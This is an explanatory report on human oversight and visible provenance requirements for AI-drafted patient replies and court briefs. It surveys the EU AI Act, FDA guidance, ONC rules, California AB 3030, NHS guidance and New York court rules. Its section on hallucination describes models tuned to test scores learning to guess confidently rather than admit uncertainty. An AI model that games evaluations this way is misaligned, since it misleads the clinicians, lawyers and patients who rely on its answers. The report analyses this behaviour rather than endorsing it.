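# Human oversight and visible provenance as assurance requirements for generative AI in medicine and law

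## What are human oversight and visible provenance, and why are they required?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to an instruction. Since the first popular chatbots appeared in late 2022, doctors, nurses and lawyers have come to use it to write first drafts of visit notes, discharge instructions, replies to patients, contracts and briefs (the written arguments a lawyer files with a court). Hospitals, courts and professional bodies generally permit this on two conditions. The first is human oversight, which means that a competent person must be in charge of the result. The second is visible provenance, which means that the people who rely on the text must be able to inspect where its contents came from. Both are required because generative AI can produce false statements in the same assured prose as true ones.

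### How a language model comes to write falsehoods

The software behind these drafts is a large language model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, defines it as a model that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a sentence. A chatbot built on such a model composes its answer by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word. It does not look the answer up in an authoritative database, and the guidance warns judges that the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate answer. The most likely wording is often accurate, but when it is not, the result is called a hallucination, such as an invented court case with a realistic name and citation.

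In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns training. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help to predict someone else's. The proof compares writing valid statements with the easier job of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter by checking whether it assigns a statement a high enough probability, so where sorting is hard, the model must also make errors when it writes. Apart from some small correction terms, its error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there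 exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of an obscure court decision are much the same kind of fact.

The second part concerns the later stage, when developers refine the model and measure it on standard tests. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so developers who tune their models to the tests end up with models that guess.

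How far hallucination can be cured is in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, but also evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof does not establish how often a given tool fails on ordinary patient messages, which a hospital would want to know.

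A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant documents, such as a patient's chart or a set of judgments, and the model writes its answer from them. This gives the model particular facts it could not have learned in training and lets the reader check the answer against the documents. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, told TechTarget that grounding its patient chatbot in the chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety (*Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*). Epic is describing its own product, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Errors remain possible because the search can miss the right document and the model can misstate the one it has. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites tests, published in 2025, in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or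 unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those figures are out of date because vendors revise their tools every few months, but the analysis by Kalai and colleagues covers models that search as well as models that do not.

### A patient reply and a court brief

The first of two examples is a reply to a patient. BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine, which share an Epic record system, receive more than five million patient messages a year. According to WashU IT, Epic's drafting tool reads the incoming message and relevant parts of the medical record, then writes a draft. The software never sends messages; a physician or another member of the care team reviews, edits or discards each draft.

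Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, writes to ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. If the draft reply recommends twice the proper dose of ibuprofen, it contains an error of commission, meaning a false statement. If it gives the correct dose for most adults but never mentions warfarin, it contains an error of omission, because it leaves out something the patient needed. The clinician who approves the reply is responsible for it, and the patient bears the harm. The clinician can look up the message, medication list, allergies, recent test results and earlier notes in one place. A list of planned features from Epic (2025) included a tool to gather the medications and results relevant to answering a message.

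The second document is a brief opposing a motion to dismiss, which is a request that the court throw the case out. A lawyer asks an AI tool to draft the argument, and the draft cites nine earlier cases. The lawyer signs the brief and takes responsibility for everything in it. If the argument rests on a case that does not exist, the client stands to lose, the opponent and the judge waste time searching for it, and the lawyer may face penalties, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did for citing fictitious cases. The lawyer can look up each cited case in a legal database and each stated fact in the case file. An omission here would be a missing controlling precedent, which is a decision the court must follow.

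An opposing lawyer has every reason to attack the brief, and a judge will read it before ruling, but nobody in a comparable role checks the clinician's work before it affects the patient. However, a careful nurse can read the whole chart, whereas the law is too large for anyone to read in full.

Both kinds of drafting are common in 2026. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians use at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81%, which *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports as a rate of use, includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Fewer physicians, 19%, use AI to draft replies to patients, up from 9% two years earlier.

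Estimates for lawyers vary more. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports 62%, up from 30% in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on more than 700 respondents. The two polls surveyed different groups of lawyers, and neither percentage distinguishes daily drafting from an occasional question to ChatGPT. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) is more informative about briefs. It found that 59% of legal professionals who already use generative AI use it to draft briefs or memos, and that 41% of law firms use the technology as organisations.

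Many law firms still lack an enforced AI policy. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites an industry survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals in which 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans for one. Only 9% said their firm enforced a written policy.

### Oversight, provenance and assurance

Human oversight means arrangements that let a competent person understand, check, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. A person may be able to do one of these but not another. A nurse with ten seconds per message can reject a draft but has no time to check it, and a junior lawyer may be able to check a filing without having the authority to hold it back. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) says that clinicians in genetic medicine must be able to understand the rationale for a recommendation, recognise an unreliable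 one and override it, which takes more than reading the output.

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, observe that many working systems reduce oversight to a single review step or a nominal approval screen. They built an alternative for medication instructions given after a consultation, which compares the generated text with the structured medication data. If the dose or timing conflicts, or a safety warning is missing, the software holds the text until a person has reviewed it. They report no study with users, so the system's effect on safety is unknown.

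Provenance is the record of where a text and its claims came from, covering sources, model, instructions, edits and approvals. It is visible when the person relying on the text can inspect it at the time of use. For example, a nurse reading a draft that mentions ibuprofen could open the patient's medication list from a link beside that sentence. A log that only the hospital's IT department can open is also provenance, but the nurse can't use it to check the draft.

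The record should include the model's version because the model can change without users noticing. In *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, Snider (2026) describes one health system's draft-reply tool. Staff validated 200 messages in August 2024, as the tool moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By April 2026 it was running on GPT-5.1, after two other models in between. The 2024 validation covered a model that no longer writes the drafts, and only someone who can see the version number would know that.

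The third term, assurance, means justified confidence that an organisation meets a requirement, based on evidence and a stated argument. The *reviewer* is the clinician, lawyer or judge who checks a draft before anyone uses it. The *assessor* is the auditor, regulator, buyer or researcher who judges whether the checking arrangements work. For the ibuprofen reply, the reviewer decides whether the draft is safe for this patient, while the assessor wants to know how often the clinic's nurses stop an unsafe draft.

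Williams, who works for a New York appellate court and studies the state's rules on AI, reduces the reviewer's task to appropriate reliance, a term from research on how people use automation. It means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. If a clinic gets 100 draft replies, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, a nurse who approves everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and all 100 replies go out with a clinician's approval. The approvals indicate that a review took place, but Williams points out that whether it did any good depends on failure rates that nobody has measured.

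Figures that organisations already collect can mislead someone assessing human oversight. For example, WashU IT cites a vendor's report that clinicians keep 85% of the content in its AI-drafted visit notes, but they could be doing so because the drafts are accurate or because they are too tired to correct them. Jerry and colleagues assign more useful signals to a supervisor who monitors the system over time without reviewing every output, such as a rise in mismatches between the drafts and the medication data, or reviewers repeatedly overriding the same kind of error.

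An assessor can test a requirement once someone has restated it as a claim that could prove false. "The clinic has human oversight" is too vague to test, but it might become "nurses at this clinic correct or discard at least 95 of every 100 drafts that contain a serious medication error". The clinic can check that claim with a seeded-error test, which means placing known errors in drafts and counting how many of those drafts the nurses correct or discard. (The threshold of 95 is illustrative; choosing a real one is a clinical judgement.) For provenance, "the brief shows its sources" might become "every citation in the draft opens the passage it relies on, and that passage supports the sentence". A lawyer can gather evidence for this claim by opening a sample of citations and comparing each passage with the sentence that cites it.

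*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) works through the same step for a contract-review assistant. Among other requirements, the assistant must display traceable source references, confidence indicators and a short summary of its reasoning for each revision it suggests, and keep detailed logs of its evidence sources. An engineer can test these software requirements without a lawyer. A second set of requirements, on people, covers procedure, training and policy, and addresses whether lawyers open the references. When many such claims must form a coherent whole, engineers arrange them in a structured argument called an assurance case. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026), each claim in such an argument must point to identified evidence.

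### Why each requirement needs the other

A reviewer who has the draft but no sources can judge little more than whether it sounds right, and fluent text usually does. To do better, she must go through the chart or do the legal research herself, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Legal writers call this the verification-value paradox, in which checking takes up the time saved in drafting, often leaving little net gain. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) write that physicians likewise spend considerable time fully verifying even good AI text, because they are professionally and legally accountable for it. Visible sources make checking faster. For example, a physician can compare the ibuprofen reply with a linked medication list in seconds.

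Visible provenance also depends on human oversight. The nine links in the brief protect nobody if the lawyer opens none of them. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that overreliance makes people less likely to question what such systems produce, and that without real scrutiny the legal guarantees of human oversight risk remaining largely formal.

The two requirements together do not catch every error. Links attach only to statements in the text, so they help reviewers find the wrong dose and the invented case, but they don't reveal what a draft leaves out. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That seems slightly too strong for the patient reply. If the nurse can see which parts of the chart the software used, and the medication list is not one of them, she knows to check it. A list of the cases that the search returned helps the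 lawyer less, because it will look complete to anyone who does not already know which case is missing.

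## What do health regulators require?

Health regulators place most duties on the companies that sell drafting tools and the organisations that use them, and fewer on the clinician who reads the draft. Their rules differ in how much they require of human review. Most of the rules described below require only that review be *possible*. For the ibuprofen reply, the software would have to show the nurse what the draft is based on and let her change or discard it. A few rules require that review *happen*, so a qualified person must read every reply before it goes out. A rule could also require that review *work*, so that the clinic would have to demonstrate that its nurses stop unsafe replies, but none of the rules below sets a rate at which reviewers must catch errors.

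### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. For the patient reply, the provider is the software vendor and the deployer is the hospital. The heaviest duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Clinical tools can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes to the EU AI Act. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare. A tool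 that only transcribes dictation or drafts appointment reminders normally falls outside both annexes.

The patient reply is a borderline case. Under EU device law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in the labelling, instructions and advertising. A vendor that sells its tool as help with correspondence will say that it is not a device. But a draft that tells a patient on warfarin how much ibuprofen to take is treatment advice, so a regulator could reasonably disagree.

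The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The original deadlines were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review lists medical devices among the Annex I products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards explaining how to comply.

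The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market at the deadline, unless their design later changes significantly. This could matter a great deal for drafting tools, because it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. The health system that Snider describes has replaced its model several times.

Article 12, one of five articles that bear on oversight and provenance, requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and deployer can identify risks and monitor how it runs. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the article lists what the log must contain, including who verified each result. It has no such list for medical tools, so a vendor could comply with a log that doesn't name the nurse who approved a reply.

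Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions covering the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and how to collect and read the logs. Nearly all of this information describes the tool in general. The hospital would learn how accurate the software was in testing, but the article does not expressly require a link between the sentence about ibuprofen and the patient's medication list.

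Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Article 14 requires that people actually review the output only for remote biometric identification, not for medical advice. Nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

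The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, in which the provider must show that typical users do catch errors. The standards may settle which reading applies.

Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no minimum time per message, but a hospital that allows its nurses ten seconds for each draft would struggle to argue that it gives them the necessary support.

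Article 50, on marking AI-generated content, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output's origin in a machine-readable form, which the patient does not see. According to the law firm VdA, the AI Omnibus postponed this duty to 2 December 2026, so it now applies. Deployers must disclose that text is AI-written only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private message to one patient is not such a publication. If a chatbot answered the patient directly, the provider would have to ensure she was told she was dealing with AI.

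Hospitals also already have a duty to train staff under rules that, as Data Protection Report notes, require providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate these systems. For a clinic using draft replies, this probably means teaching nurses what kinds of errors the drafts can contain.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the one issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets are in the statute.

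Software stays outside device regulation only if it meets all four:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's chart or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

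The fourth criterion is the closest US health regulation comes to a general requirement of visible provenance. The FDA recommends that vendors meet it by stating the intended user and patients, identifying the medical information the software needs, and describing in plain language how the software was developed and tested. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything unknown, including missing or corrupted data.

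In the FDA's examples, software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease passes the test because it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because the clinician can't see which parts of the record it used, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables drove the recommendation. A tool that ranks treatments for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify which studies best match the patient.

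The flag for missing information is the most useful item for the ibuprofen reply, since it could alert the nurse that the software had not retrieved the medication list. The flag works only if the software is set up to expect such a list.

It is less clear whether a language model can pass the rest of the test. A draft that recommends one drug at one dose looks like a specific treatment directive, which fails the third criterion. However, the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples, which resembles AI drafting, is software that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. But the FDA would treat the same software as a device if nobody could verify that the information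 it used came from well-understood and accepted sources. The vendor of a tool built on a general-purpose model would therefore need to show that the recommendation came from the chart or a guideline, not from training text of mixed quality. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

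The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation and because automation bias grows under pressure. Covington points out that the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical, though deciding what to do about a sore knee presumably isn't one. The FDA judges software by the task the vendor intends it for and assumes a user with enough time and training, so a non-urgent tool keeps its legal status even when a clinic gives it to a hurried nurse.

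The fourth criterion requires that review be possible. The guidance does not directly address whether review works, though it notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Software that advises patients or caregivers directly, without a professional, is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. If the clinic let the tool send the ibuprofen reply by itself, the vendor could no longer rely on the exclusion.

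### The US rule on source attributes

Another US rule addresses provenance by requiring a description of the tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified products that offer predictive tools have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language version by direct display, by drilling down or through a link.

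The rule still stands in early December 2026, but ONC's deregulatory rule, HTI-5, will remove the 31 attributes and an accompanying duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, GAO. ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but kept the one affecting AI. It first proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, but the final rule removed 14 and revised seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

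According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the proposed removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and govern software, not clinicians at the bedside. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

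The commenters have the stronger argument. A nurse deciding about one message gains little from a description of training data, so it is unsurprising that few clinicians looked. The description is much more useful to a hospital choosing between two vendors, or to an assessor comparing a vendor's promises with its product's record. ONC's observation about clinicians is weak evidence of how useful the description is to hospitals and assessors. FDA device review is also a poor substitute, because it doesn't cover many decision-support tools in health records.

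Even in its full form, the rule would have helped little with the ibuprofen draft. It covered technology that learns from training data and supports decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That definition is broad enough to include some generative tools, but a vendor could argue that drafting a letter is not decision support. The attributes also describe the model, not the source of each sentence. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to require it in the purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic advises asking for it again with every model update.

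### Rules that require a clinician to read the text

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. Messages about scheduling, billing and other administrative matters are exempt. Each covered message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat.

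Neither of AB 3030's requirements applies if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message. The clinic can therefore either tell the patient about the AI or have a clinician check the text. This makes AB 3030 one of the few rules that attach a legal consequence to human review. It also treats oversight as a replacement for provenance, at least from the patient's point of view, because once the nurse has reviewed the ibuprofen reply, the clinic need not tell the patient that software wrote it.

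One argument for the exemption is that the nurse has adopted the advice as her own, and patients do not expect to hear which template or reference book a clinician used. A disclaimer on every reviewed message might also teach patients to ignore disclaimers, including those on messages nobody checked. But the statute does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum review time and does not require the nurse to open the chart or the clinic to keep a record of the review. A quick skim could therefore qualify as well as a careful comparison with the medication list, and a patient whose message was only skimmed would not see the disclaimer that might have led her to ask a pharmacist.

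NHS England's April 2025 guidance covers ambient scribes, which are AI tools that listen to a consultation and write a note, and often a letter as well. Under the guidance, clinicians should review the output and correct it where necessary before relying on it, and the NHS organisation may still be liable if a wrong note harms someone. The guidance treats tools that summarise a consultation, rather than only transcribe it, as likely medical devices that need at least the lowest class of registration with the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Manufacturers in that class declare their own compliance.

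The guidance also points to two mandatory NHS standards on clinical risk, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both groups must identify and assess hazards and keep a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough in use. For a scribe, one obvious hazard is that it omits an allergy the patient mentioned and the doctor doesn't notice. An organisation that relies on the doctor to control that hazard has to justify doing so. The NHS arrangements therefore come closer than AB 3030 to requiring that review be effective, although neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

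A doctor's review of a scribe's note is also usually harder to assess later than a nurse's review of a draft reply. The nurse checks the reply against the patient's message and chart, which will both still be available next year. The best evidence for a consultation note is the recording, but data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. If the hospital deletes the recording soon after the doctor approves the note, an assessor can no longer check what the doctor should have caught.

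### What each rule requires for the ibuprofen reply

The table applies each rule to the drafted reply. The NHS guidance covers consultations, so its row is an analogy. The last column contains suggestions, because most of the rules do not specify what proof would be enough.

| Rule | Who must act | What it requires of review | Record that would support compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12–14 (from 2 August 2028, if the tool is a high-risk device) | Vendor | Possible | Instructions for use, design documents, working logs |
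| EU AI Act, Article 26 (same date and condition) | Hospital | Possible, with trained and supported staff | Names and training of overseers, staffing levels, logs for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 marking (now) | Vendor | Nothing | A test in which software detects the mark in generated drafts |
| FDA's fourth criterion (now, for tools that claim the exclusion) | Vendor | Possible | Labelling, the screen the nurse sees, usability tests |
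| ONC source attributes (until 28 December 2026) | Vendor of certified software | Nothing | The attributes for the version in use |
| AB 3030 (now, in California) | Clinic or physician's office | Happen, or else a disclaimer | The draft, the text as sent, the reviewer's name and licence, the time |
| NHS England guidance (now, for scribes) | NHS organisation and clinician | Happen, with a safety argument | Approval record, hazard log, safety case |

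Suppose a California nurse opens the ibuprofen draft, reads it once and sends it after ten seconds. The draft doesn't mention the patient's warfarin. Because the nurse is licensed and read the message, the clinic has a good argument that it owed the patient no disclaimer. The vendor may also have met the FDA's fourth criterion, since the medication list was one click away. The patient has still received unsafe advice, and any negligence claim she may have would arise only after she bleeds.

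To know whether its reviews work, a clinic would have to do more than these rules require. It would need to keep both the draft and the sent text, so that it could count the changes, and it would need a way to judge whether the unchanged drafts were correct.

WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, is an example of what such records can show. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases, according to documents that a digital rights group obtained through a lawsuit and that Nonalgorithmic discusses. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved, which is good evidence that review took place and changed outcomes. Determining whether the clinicians were right would require re-examining the reversed cases.

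### Should AI be supervised like a trainee clinician?

Bakul Patel, a former head of digital health at the FDA who now works for Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who once ran ONC, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that device rules are the wrong starting point for generative tools. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports their reasoning. Device regulators assess a product before sale, but nobody could evaluate every exchange a generative tool might have, and an early assessment cannot show how the tool will behave once it is sold. Patel and Blumenthal would instead treat such a tool somewhat like a new doctor. It would take certification exams, work under expert clinicians as a resident does, and be retrained and recertified over time. The FDA or a new national board with public and private members could certify it.

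Zabolotnii and colleagues, two of whom work for a health technology company, propose a similar progression in more detail. At the lowest of their three levels, the AI only flags discrepancies for people to check. If it proves reliable, it can suggest wording and priorities while people review all its output. It can take limited actions of its own only after convincing evidence that it behaves safely, and only within defined boundaries and under continued supervision. Under this scheme, the ibuprofen tool would be at the middle level, and a clinic could not let it send replies by itself just because the drafts read well.

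Both proposals are attractive because they make permission depend on performance. A period of supervised practice would produce corrected drafts, which are evidence of how often the tool errs and what its supervisors change. Neither the FDA's fourth criterion nor AB 3030 requires anyone to collect this evidence.

The comparison with doctors has limits. A model may pass an exam question about the danger of combining warfarin and ibuprofen, but it will still write an unsafe reply if the software never gives it the patient's medication list. The certifying body would therefore have to test the whole system as installed in the clinic. A vendor can also replace the model behind a tool overnight, so the certified model may no longer be the one in use. Recertifying after every replacement might cost as much as the device approvals that Patel and Blumenthal consider unsuitable. A doctor who gives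 dangerous advice can lose her licence and livelihood, whereas decertifying a model would reduce its vendor's revenue. The residency approach does not settle who is responsible for the harm already done.

Since 2022, US law has allowed device makers to get advance approval for planned changes, including updates to AI models. This partly answers the objection that device law is too static for products that evolve. Advance approval does not help with tools whose range of possible outputs is practically unlimited, and Patel and Blumenthal have a point about those. They describe their proposal as "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism", which leaves it unclear whether a certified tool would still have to satisfy the FDA. Patel works for Google, which would have an interest in whether FDA requirements still applied.

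Chevon Rariy, a physician on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, welcomed the proposal but raised the most practical objection to it, telling Craven that clinicians are already burnt out and that asking them to audit every output for errors and bias is not realistic in the long run. Teaching hospitals assign senior doctors to supervise residents and give them time to do it, but a clinic that bought a drafting tool to save its nurses time has little reason to set aside staff time for checking the tool's output.

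## What do courts and lawyers' professional bodies require?

Courts and bar associations put the main duty on the person who signs a document. The signer is responsible for a false citation regardless of who or what produced it, and these rules impose no duty to the court on the company that sold the drafting tool. For the brief opposing the motion to dismiss, the lawyer must understand the tool, check its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require, and then review the finished brief and sign it. Williams finds much the same sequence throughout New York's court rules, policies and bar guidance. None of the rules below specifies what share of errors the lawyer's review must catch.

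### Understanding the tool and deciding how much to check

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, addressed these duties in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which most states have adapted into binding rules.

Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of the "capabilities and limitations" of the tool she uses, but she need not become an expert and may draw on other people's expertise. For the brief, she would presumably want to know whether the tool searches a legal database, which courts that database covers and how recent it is. Finding out how often the tool errs is harder. Williams reports that the New York State Bar Association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, although it still tells lawyers in its ethics guidance to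 vet tools for reliability.

Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the specific task. She may check less where earlier testing or experience with the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the opinion's example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has first read a smaller set, compared it with the tool's summaries and found the summaries accurate.

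This is a sensible allowance, but the opinion sets no sample size or required level of accuracy. Suppose she compares 20 summaries and finds no mistakes. A tool that gets 14% of summaries wrong would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. Results also may not carry over to other work. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones, a task for which her earlier experience is of little use in judging the tool.

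The allowance is even more limited for court filings. Before submitting anything to a court, the opinion requires lawyers to review the AI's output, including its citations, and to correct misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. A lawyer who found no errors in earlier briefs would still have to check every citation in the next one. The mention of missing authority is unusual, because most rules on AI filings concentrate on invented cases. The New York City Bar Association's 2024 opinion suggests looking for omissions by supplementing the AI's research with human research.

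### What a signature certifies in New York

New York turned the last two duties, review and signature, into a court rule. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the state's court rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases. Its statewide policy is that courts should neither prohibit the use of AI in preparing court papers nor require people to disclose it when they file, and it includes a model rule that each judge may adopt.

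Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper should understand the tool's capabilities and limitations. She must "carefully review" the paper and check for herself that none of its cases, statutes or other material is invented. Her signature certifies that she did this review and that the paper contains nothing invented. The signer may face sanctions if the judge finds otherwise.

If a judge has not adopted the model rule, an older rule still applies. Gerald Lebovits, a New York trial judge, explains in *AI and the Courts* (2026) that under this older rule, signing a court paper certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, it is not frivolous. False statements of material fact count as frivolous. The model rule is stricter as written, because the signer certifies that the paper contains nothing fabricated, with no exception for reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who checked diligently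 but missed one invented case would therefore have certified something untrue. Judges still have discretion over the penalty. In an August 2026 case that Lebovits describes, the court assumed that AI had fabricated one quotation in a lawyer's brief and imposed no sanction.

Suppose the lawyer's brief has three defects. One of its nine cases does not exist, another is real but held the opposite of what the brief claims, and a controlling precedent is missing. The invented case makes her certification false. It is less clear whether the misdescribed case does, since that case exists, but lawyers have a separate professional duty not to make false statements of law to a court. The certification does not cover the missing precedent. Lawyers must disclose controlling authority that they know to be directly adverse, but a lawyer who relied on the tool's search may not know the precedent exists.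 Her general duty of competence might still apply.

The certification therefore most clearly covers the error that is easiest to check, since anyone with a legal database can look up a case name. It also doesn't specify a method of review. A lawyer who spent three hours reading the cases would sign the same certification as one who spent ten minutes confirming their names. If all nine cases are real, the judge has little reason to ask how thoroughly the lawyer reviewed them.

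It is also unclear which software the rule covers. The draft that New York published for comment applied to generative AI, but the final version applies to AI in general. Lebovits points out that this leaves doubt about whether the rule covers AI features in established legal research services and the summaries that search engines now display automatically. This should matter little to a careful lawyer, who has to check the brief whatever software she used.

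### People without lawyers

The model rule applies to every "attorney or party", so a tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer makes the same certification as an attorney. The older signature rule also applies to people who represent themselves. In *Julien v. Arthur*, decided in May 2026, a New York appeals court imposed a $250 sanction on an unrepresented litigant for citing one nonexistent case.

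In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the committee that drafted Part 161 observed that these litigants lack lawyers' opportunities to learn about AI through professional courses and may not know the procedural rules that a reminder would refer to. It doubted that courts could meaningfully restrict their use of AI and worried that trying to do so would impede access to the courts. It was instead considering written guidance at the start of a case and instructional videos.

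A fair argument for holding everyone to one standard is that an invented case wastes the opponent's and the judge's time whoever cites it. But the tenant may have no subscription to a legal database and no training in reading a judgment. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can assess the quality of AI-written legal text. Many of them have few alternatives. A 2022 study he cites found that low-income Americans get insufficient help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems.

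AI has also made unrepresented litigants' filings look better. Lebovits describes a Canadian study from August 2026 in which judges reported that the filings had become clearer and better organised, but that the arguments had improved little. So a judge can no longer take a tidy document as a sign that somebody competent checked it.

### England and Wales

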